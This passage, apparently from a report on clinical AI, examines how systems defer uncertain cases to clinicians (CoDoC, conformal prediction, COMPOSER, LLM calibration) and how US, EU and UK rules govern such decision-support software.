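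| AI score | AI right in past cases | Radiologists right in past cases | Who decides new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.05 | 99.8% | 97% | AI |
| About 0.45 | 80% | 90% | Radiologist |
| About 0.95 | 95% | 93% | AI |

The real system weighs missed disease and false alarms separately, so a screening programme can choose which to reduce. It also smooths past results across neighbouring scores. When there are few cancers to learn from, many different sets of thresholds fit the past results equally well, and smoothing picks one. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing made almost no difference on large datasets but helped on an American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

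Their main test used the mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a breast cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

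When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it did slightly better than double reading on both measures, with a third as many readings. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

Dvijotham and colleagues also describe the version with one radiologist as more accurate than double reading. That claim is weaker, because this version had higher specificity but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower. They count a loss of less than five points as "non-inferior". In this group of women, using this version would mean about 13 more missed cancers and about 100 fewer false alarms, a trade many screening programmes would refuse.

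The tuberculosis results show when deferral can't help. In Bangladesh, 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and a sputum test, and five commercial AI products and a group of radiologists read the X-rays. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the products, with a human reading the X-rays of roughly one in every three or four people, but it didn't improve the two best products. Even when the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage, by training it on the test data and letting it defer up to ten separate ranges of scores, it could barely improve on those two. The radiologists were much less accurate than the products overall, and the scores couldn't be used to identify the cases the radiologists would have got right. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

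All of these results come from replaying old cases, in which radiologists had read everyone's images in the ordinary way. A radiologist who receives only the hard third of cases, and knows the AI was unsure about them, may read differently. CoDoC would also leave about two-thirds of the British women with no human reading, whereas in MASAI a radiologist read every mammogram. Dvijotham and colleagues accept that prospective studies need to confirm the benefit.

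### Risk-coverage curves

A hospital without records of clinicians' opinions can still hand over the cases in which the AI has the least confidence. A risk-coverage curve shows what it gains. Coverage is the share of cases the AI keeps, and "risk" here means the error rate among those cases. This made-up example has 1,000 cases:

| Lowest confidence at which the AI keeps a case | Coverage | Errors among kept cases | Error rate among kept cases |
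|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 8 | 2.0% |
| 85% | 70% | 38 | 5.4% |
| 70% | 90% | 88 | 9.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 130 | 13.0% |

Like the c statistic, the curve depends only on ranking, so a good curve doesn't show that the confidence is calibrated.

It also leaves out what happens to the other cases. At 40% coverage, people decide 600 cases. If they get 15% of them wrong, the total is 98 errors, fewer than the AI would make alone. If they get 25% wrong, the total is 158. Both outcomes are plausible, because cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too.

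### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right answer. For a model that sorts patients into "urgent" and "not urgent", it could work like this:

1. Take 99 past cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. For each case, subtract the probability the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
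3. Sort the results. For a 90% guarantee, take the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new patient, keep every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.65, or 35%.

If the model gives a new patient a 90% probability of being urgent, only "urgent" stays in the set of possible answers, and the software can act on it. If the probability is 55%, both "urgent" and "not urgent" stay in the set, and the case goes to a human. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* describes a model of this type that predicts deaths from sepsis and flags a patient for clinician review when it can't rule out either survival or death.

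The guarantee holds however bad the model is, since a bad model produces more sets with both answers. But it holds only if the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning they could have come in any order from the same pool. A new scanner, a flu epidemic or a move to another hospital can break that assumption, and then the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all cases, including those where the set contains both possible answers and so can't be wrong. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 50 get both answers and go to a human, while the other 50 get one answer and stay with the AI. If ten of the single answers are wrong, 90% of the sets include the right answer, as guaranteed, but the AI is wrong in 20% of the cases it keeps.

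In a real example from law, Saka, who works at a legal AI company, tested software that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in each of 1,000 cases. An ordinary conformal rule with a 95% target let the software decide 29% of the cases alone, but it got only 86% of those right. A stricter rule, which limited errors among the cases the software decided, raised accuracy to 96.8% but let it decide only 14% of the cases. This result seems to come from a simple word-frequency model, because the language models in the study scored only 200 cases.

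The stricter rule also failed on the rarer class, where a medical version would most need to work. About 90% of the cases were violations, and for "no violation" answers the error limit didn't hold in 46% of the repeated tests. Rare classes are hard to certify because there are few cases to test. A hospital that tests software on 25 patients with a rare disease and finds no errors can only rule out an error rate above about 11%.

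### COMPOSER and unfamiliar patients

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego that uses conformal prediction to check whether a patient resembles those it was trained on. The model condenses the patient's measurements into a short numerical summary and compares it with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the summary fits neither closely enough, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. Typing errors, missing tests or an unusual patient can cause this.

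In tests on data from two health systems, COMPOSER labelled about 20% of its checks on patients without sepsis as indeterminate, compared with 8% for those with sepsis. A patient has many checks during a stay, so a single indeterminate result seldom matters. In a typical test group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had nothing but indeterminate results in the hours when a warning would have counted.

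In intensive care at the second health system, COMPOSER produced 85% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network, but the share of its alarms that were true was barely higher, at 24.3% versus 23.0%. Both models were set to catch 80% of cases, so such a large fall in false alarms should have raised that share far more. The two figures probably count alarms in different ways, so the 85% should be read with caution.

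An indeterminate result prevents an alert, so it doesn't prompt anyone to look at the patient, whereas a CoDoC deferral passes the case to a clinician. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat these patients differently from those with a low score. They suggest sorting the results by cause, so that a patient with too many missing values might get more blood tests. Sorting them seems essential, because staff who see no difference between "indeterminate" and "low risk" may take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

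Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied the use of COMPOSER at two emergency departments. Its alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to tell a doctor. Each nurse saw an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and more than half the time said they would notify a doctor immediately.

After COMPOSER's launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model predicted 11.4% without it, giving an estimated reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). But the rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall. The before-and-after study had no comparison hospitals, and it can't show whether the indeterminate label contributed.

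The team has since added a step for uncertain cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that when COMPOSER's score falls in a range where few alerts are true, a language model considers 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that mimic sepsis, before the case reaches a person.

### Calibrating a language model's confidence

A language model can give a confidence level with its diagnosis. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these confidence levels are good enough for deciding which cases to hand to a human, using 955 lung nodules (small spots on CT scans). Instead of the scan, the model received a sentence listing the nodule's size, position and eight features that radiologists had rated, such as how spiky its edge was.

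The researchers corrected the stated confidence with a method called Platt scaling:

calibrated probability = σ(A × logit(stated probability) + B)

Here logit(c) is the natural logarithm of c ÷ (1 − c), and σ converts the result back into a probability. The software chooses A and B to fit a set of past cases. If A were 0.5 and B were 0, a stated 90% would become 75%. ConfTriage accepted the language model's answer when the calibrated probability of cancer was below 22% or above 78%, and otherwise passed the nodule on.

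Calibration cut the average gap between stated and observed rates from 8.5 to 4.2 percentage points. At the same cut-offs, the share of nodules the language model kept rose from 65% to 77%, and overall performance improved slightly. The combined system was right for 86.9% of nodules, compared with 83.0% for the best language model alone.

ConfTriage sent the uncertain nodules to an image-reading model, not to a human. That model was right 85.1% of the time by itself. The test also favoured the system. The correct answers were radiologists' opinions, not biopsy results, and the nodule descriptions came from the same radiologists' ratings. The test left out nodules the radiologists had found ambiguous, which are the ones a deferral rule most needs to handle. A hospital using ConfTriage would also need someone to rate eight features of every nodule first, so much of the radiologist's work would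 remain.

### Recognising when information is missing

A model may also need to ask a question before it gives advice. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each action on a fixed list. The researchers report no relationship with TypeSafe and no external funding, but they haven't yet released their code.

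At each of 135 points in 62 reconstructed cases, Jev and four general language models chose between asking for more information, self-care, a non-urgent appointment and urgent care. The researchers scored the probabilities with the Brier score, which for one decision is:

Brier score = sum over the four actions of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct action and 0 for the others, and lower scores are better. A model that gives every action a 25% probability scores 0.75. Jev had the best average score, 0.61, but came fourth of the five models at choosing the correct action.

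Despite its low Brier score, Jev rarely asked for more information when it should have. Asking was the correct action in 37 of the 135 decisions, and Jev did so in three of them. The best of the other models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in ten. The researchers had turned reasoning off or down to get fast answers, so these models might do better with time to reason.

The researchers then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about whether there was enough information. It now flagged 36 of the 37 cases that needed clarification, but also about 54 of the other 98. With a stricter threshold, chosen on other cases, it flagged 26 of the 37 and raised 15 false alarms. That balance looks more usable, and the researchers reached it by changing the question and the threshold, without changing the model.

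Calibration alone would have been a poor guide here. A baseline that gave every patient the same four probabilities, based on how common each action was, was almost perfectly calibrated, with an average calibration gap of 0.009 compared with 0.226 for Jev. But because its probabilities never changed, it was useless for deciding what any patient needed.

### When two models agree

Another way to detect uncertainty is to give the same case to two models and send it to a human if they disagree. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, using five pairs of models and 300 messages from a public medical website. The two models in a pair disagreed on 32% to 43% of the messages, depending on the pair. The table shows how often the models were right when they agreed.

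| Label both models chose | Share correct, across the five pairs |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91% to 98% |
| Schedule a visit | 54% to 63% |
| Urgent review within 24 to 48 hours | 24% to 27% |
| Emergency | 45% to 56% |

Agreement between the models was a good sign that a self-care label was correct, but not that an urgent one was. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 agreed on "urgent" for 66 messages, although only 37 of the 300 were urgent. They were wrong about 49 of the 66, and the published counts imply that at least 33 of those 49 patients needed less urgent care. The prompt probably explains part of this, because it told every model to choose the more serious label when in doubt, so two models could agree without either having good evidence.

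Mistakes in that direction take up clinicians' time but are unlikely to harm the patient. None of the four leading models put any of the 26 emergencies in the two least urgent groups, though 26 is too few to establish safety. Two researchers produced the correct labels by revising an AI model's answers, with no clinician involved, so some of the apparent errors may be disputable.

Zhou and Li suggest that software might handle messages that both models label self-care, with audits, while people review anything urgent. That is sensible, but it saves much less work than one would expect from the disagreement rates. Pairs of models agreed on self-care for only 47 to 75 of the 300 messages, so if people read everything else, they would still read at least three-quarters of the total.

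### Errors made with confidence

A rule based on uncertainty can't catch a mistake the AI makes with high confidence. In the risk-coverage example, eight errors remained among the 400 most confident answers, and no one would have reviewed them. Familiarity checks like COMPOSER's don't solve this, because a patient can resemble thousands of others and still be the exception. A second opinion doesn't solve it either if both readers make the same mistake, as happened with the 33 patients in LungIMPACT whose lung cancer both the software and the report missed.

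Random audits can at least measure how often an AI system is wrong in the cases it decides alone. Suppose it decides 2,000 such cases a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Checking 100 at random would find about two of the 40 errors. That is enough to detect a rise in the error rate to 10%, but too late for most of the patients affected.

Fixed rules that don't depend on the AI's confidence can protect individual patients, much as the rapid ECG rule in the Californian emergency departments protected patients from triage errors. For example, a hospital could send everyone with certain symptoms to a clinician, whatever the AI's answer.

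### The work that deferral creates

Studies of deferral usually measure workload by counting cases or readings, but the cases passed to humans are harder and take longer. In PRAIM, radiologists spent about twice as long on untagged mammograms as on those the AI had tagged as normal. If the same ratio applied to CoDoC, removing two-thirds of the readings would save only about half of the radiologists' time.

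Deferred cases also have to wait for someone to review them. According to the queueing formula for one radiologist, the average wait more than doubles when the radiologist goes from 80% busy to 90% busy. A modest increase in deferrals can therefore cause long delays for every case in the queue, including urgent ones. The formula at the start of this section doesn't account for this, because it assigns the same penalty to every false alarm, even though the tenth on a busy night does more harm than the first.

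A hospital may therefore need to start from the number of cases its staff can review. If they can review 300 of the 1,000 cases in the risk-coverage example, the AI keeps 700 and gets 5.4% of them wrong. If that error rate is too high, moving the threshold won't help, and the hospital needs more reviewers or a better model.

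## What American, European and British rules require such systems to show

A hospital can set its own thresholds and deferral rules, but regulators also influence what its software shows clinicians. In the United States, whether software needs federal clearance can depend on whether it shows the basis of its advice.

### The American test for unregulated software

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance isn't legally binding. The FDA revised it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

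1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

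The software in LungIMPACT and MASAI would fail the first criterion because it analyses images. Some ward monitoring software fails too, because repeated readings can form a pattern, whereas a single blood pressure reading is medical information. For example, software that checks hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of deterioration is a device, according to the guidance transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

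For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that vendors describe in plain language the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and show which data are missing or unexpected. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the new version puts more emphasis on usability and avoiding information overload.

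In one of the FDA's examples, software fails only this criterion. The program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The decision isn't urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the evidence. The program still counts as a device because the vendor doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the training and validation data, or the key variables behind each recommendation.

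The fourth criterion nearly requires a reasoning trail, but it doesn't require proof that an explanation is faithful. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing, but a language model that writes plausible, unfaithful reasons might do well in such a test.

The FDA hasn't explained how it would treat a model of that kind. The guidance mentions AI and machine learning only in passing, as methods a vendor might describe, so Covington is nearly right to call it silent on AI.

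### Time-critical alerts and risk scores

An urgent alert can't qualify for the exemption, however good its explanation. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act immediately is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It therefore classes software as a device if the software detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician.

The agency links this position to automation bias, which it expects to increase when clinicians have too little time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the agency for basing this concern on a single article from 2004. The concern is reasonable, although one article is weak support for it. The agency also assumes that clinicians who do have time will use the displayed basis to judge the advice. This is more doubtful, since experiments suggest that explanations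 may not prevent over-reliance.

Risk scores have become easier to sell without review. The 2022 version of the guidance treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which failed the third criterion. The FDA has since deleted that statement (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). It now applies "enforcement discretion" to some risk scores, meaning that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against them, but it can withdraw this discretion later.

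| Software | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulatory events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Enforcement discretion |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Regulates as a device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Enforcement discretion |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Regulates as a device |

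Under this approach, a system like eCARTv5, which predicts deterioration within 24 hours, would be a device. But the guidance doesn't define "time-critical", and Gonzalez and Newberger note that it is unclear how far ahead a prediction must be to avoid review. A model that predicts deterioration over the next week might or might not need review. The lack of a definition also gives vendors a reason to describe a product as a planning tool, even if ward staff will use it to decide which patients to see that night.

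### Triage software that may not mark the image

Radiology triage software has its own device class, and the rules for it restrict explanations. The federal regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, defines the class as software that notifies clinicians when a time-sensitive image is ready to review but doesn't direct them to any particular part of it (FindLaw, 2025). The software also may not remove cases from the reading queue, and the usual standard of care remains the default for every case.

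A product in this class is therefore not allowed to circle the place that caused the flag. According to the FDA entry for this type of product, the image analysis provides only triage and notification. Innolitics' database of cleared devices includes one example, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage. It checks chest X-rays for fluid or air around the lungs and gives a result for the whole case, without pointing to any part of the image.

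The version of qXR used in LungIMPACT would not fit this class, because it marked suspicious areas and named the findings. American radiology software can still mark images if the FDA regulates it as detection or diagnosis software, but a vendor can't add marks to a triage product and keep it in the triage class.

The decision-support guidance and the triage regulation seem to protect clinicians' judgement in opposite ways. Under the guidance, clinicians should be able to see the basis of a recommendation so that they can question it. The regulation prevents triage software from pointing to a location, so radiologists have to search the whole image. That may reduce the risk that they stop looking after checking a marked area, but it also means that when they think a flag is wrong, they have no stated reason for it that they can assess.

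The regulation is stricter about testing than about explanation. Developers must show that the software provides effective triage, test its stand-alone performance and report results, with confidence intervals, for important groups of patients. The regulation cites faster review of prioritised images as an example of effectiveness. In LungIMPACT, faster reports had no detectable effect on the time to diagnosis, which shows the weakness of that measure.

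### The health-record rule and its withdrawal

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, applied to vendors of certified health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the certification standards, issued it. The rule had a wide reach because 99% of US hospitals reported having a certified record system in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

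HTI-1 required vendors to supply facts, known as source attributes, about each decision-support tool. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* counts 13 attributes for tools based on published evidence and 31 for predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes including the tool's funding source, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its use of demographic data, and descriptions of the training and test data. Vendors also had to disclose external validation and measures of validity and fairness, as ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) sets out. Users could see the information on the screen, click through to it or follow a link.

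These disclosures described the model as a whole, so a doctor couldn't use them to learn why a particular patient had a high score. They could still have helped a hospital decide whether to buy a tool. For example, a good description of the training data for Epic's first sepsis model might have revealed that developers had based the time of onset on when clinicians intervened.

In December 2025, ONC proposed withdrawing the requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

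ONC published the proposal as a final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. The rule removes the source attributes and the requirement for vendors to manage the risks of predictive tools, though ONC dropped many of the other cuts it had proposed. Annual review requirements for AI tools are also ending, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

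According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the agency acted partly because developers had reported that most clinical users didn't engage with the information. This is a weak reason to withdraw it, because hospital committees could use it when they choose a product. The developers' claim is plausible, though, since few doctors will read about training data during a ward round. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, and Legal 500 expects many of the removed capabilities to depend on contracts in future. A large health system can probably insist on such terms more easily than a small rural hospital.

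The withdrawal doesn't affect the FDA's rules. A sepsis alert that counts as a device still needs clearance, even if its vendor no longer has to supply source attributes.

### European duties and the patient's right to an explanation

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. A separate list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage systems.

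Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider to supply instructions to the organisation that uses the system. These must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also include information that helps users interpret the output.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article requires only that good oversight be possible, so a hospital could formally comply even if its night staff are too busy to question the system's output.

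Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation when a hospital bases a decision on the output of a system on the Act's high-risk list, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health. The hospital must describe the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to explain the model's internal workings.

A triage nurse might accept the software's suggested level 4 for a man with stomach pain, who then waits five hours with a burst appendix. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, he could plausibly ask the hospital what the software had suggested and why the nurse agreed. A patient whose sepsis alert came too late might not have the same right, because the article doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Courts may also have to decide whether assigning a place in a queue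 is a significant enough decision for the article to apply.

The EU AI Act's original timetable applied the high-risk duties to listed uses, including emergency triage, from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for medical devices. Under either timetable, the duties for AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device do not yet apply in December 2026.

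### British hazard logs

The NHS has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), the standards require a hazard log, a safety case arguing that the remaining risks are acceptable, and monitoring after the software goes live.

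A hazard log records what could go wrong and what the organisation has done about it. A made-up entry for a ward early-warning system might read as follows.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The score stays low while a patient deteriorates |
| Possible cause | The last lactate result is out of date and nobody has repeated the test |
| Possible harm | A doctor sees the patient too late |
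| Control | The screen marks the score as incomplete and prompts a new test |
| Evidence | Staff noticed the prompt in tests with simulated patients |

Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, writes that the standards focus on process and documentation and don't define what evidence of an AI system's reasoning should look like. Gigiu proposes adding explanations to the existing documents at five points, from identifying hazards to monitoring the system in use. In the entry above, for instance, the manufacturer could add an analysis of how strongly the scores depend on lactate. After launch, the hospital could check whether the inputs that most affect the scores have changed.

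This is a promising use for explanations because the safety officer reading them has time to look for patterns across many patients. For Epic's first sepsis model, a ranking of inputs might have shown how much the score depended on antibiotic orders.

Gigiu's proposal has not been tested in practice, and its worked example is a simulated sepsis system. It accepts many explanation methods as evidence, including summaries of a language model's reasoning. If such a summary is plausible but unfaithful to how the model reached its output, adding it to the hazard log could make the safety case look stronger without making the system safer. A manufacturer would have to test whether the explanation is faithful before adding it.

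### Staged oversight in Utah

An acne-prescribing pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can reduce human review in steps. It began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes three stages:

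| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The early stages can detect common errors but not rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake in one patient in ten, the physician will almost certainly have a chance to catch one among the first 100. If the rate is one in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that no such mistake occurs in the first 100 patients, and a 61% chance that none occurs in all 500. That risk may be acceptable for an AI that suggests a short list of acne creams, but it would be much less acceptable for one that decides which patients with chest pain can wait.

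The stages also depend on the number of patients treated. A stricter scheme would loosen oversight only if the error rate was below a stated limit, and would restore the earlier stage if the rate rose.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy that help describe what changes during the pilot. The examples below apply its definitions to the kinds of systems already described.

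| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A chart of a patient's past test results |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | A sepsis alert that a doctor can dismiss |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Utah's first 100 patients |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Utah's later patients |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | None |

A system moves from A2 to A3 when the AI can act without a person approving the case. In Utah this happens after the 100th patient. The later move from reviewing decisions to checking a sample doesn't change the level, although it greatly reduces the chance that anyone will notice a given mistake. The level alone therefore doesn't show how closely people supervise a system.

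Liu and Liu classify each task and action separately, which suits systems that rank cases. In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI's role in detecting cancer was only advisory. But a score of 1 to 9 also cancelled the second reading, and nobody approved each cancellation, so that action looks more like A3.

The proposal would require a record of what each system may do and under what conditions, and a safety case with evidence from where staff use the system. It also includes ways to suspend the AI's authority or move it to a lower level. Liu and Liu don't treat more autonomy as a goal, and they call for independent tests of whether different people classify the same system the same way. At level A2, they require approval to be informed and specific to the case, so a physician who signs 100 prescriptions without reading them would not provide the intended safeguard.

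### Which rules require calibration

None of the American, European or British rules described here specifically requires comparing stated risks with observed outcomes. Some require evidence of performance, while others require only disclosure.

| Rule | What it asks for | Calibration against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| FDA decision-support guidance | Disclosure of inputs, method, data and validation results | Not specified |
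| US radiology triage regulation | Tests of accuracy and of effective triage | Not specified |
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Disclosure of measures of validity and fairness | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | An appropriate level of accuracy, stated in the instructions | Not specified |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable | Not specified |

A vendor could report calibration under any of these rules, and a British safety officer could record a badly calibrated score as a hazard. But a vendor might instead report only how well the model ranks patients or how many cases it detects.

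Calibration matters less for software that shows only a flag, because the radiologist sees no percentage that could be misleading. But TREWS shows doctors an estimated likelihood of severe sepsis and death, and Bayesian Health's performance targets for the commercial version covered sensitivity and specificity, which don't measure calibration.

American rules leave the largest gap for long-term risk scores under enforcement discretion. Suppose a lung transplant tool predicts that 20% of a group of patients will die within a year, but only 10% do. Some patients might decline an operation they would have accepted if they had known the true risk. The vendor should disclose how it validated the tool, but because the FDA doesn't intend to require clearance, the hospital may be the first to compare the predictions with its patients' outcomes.
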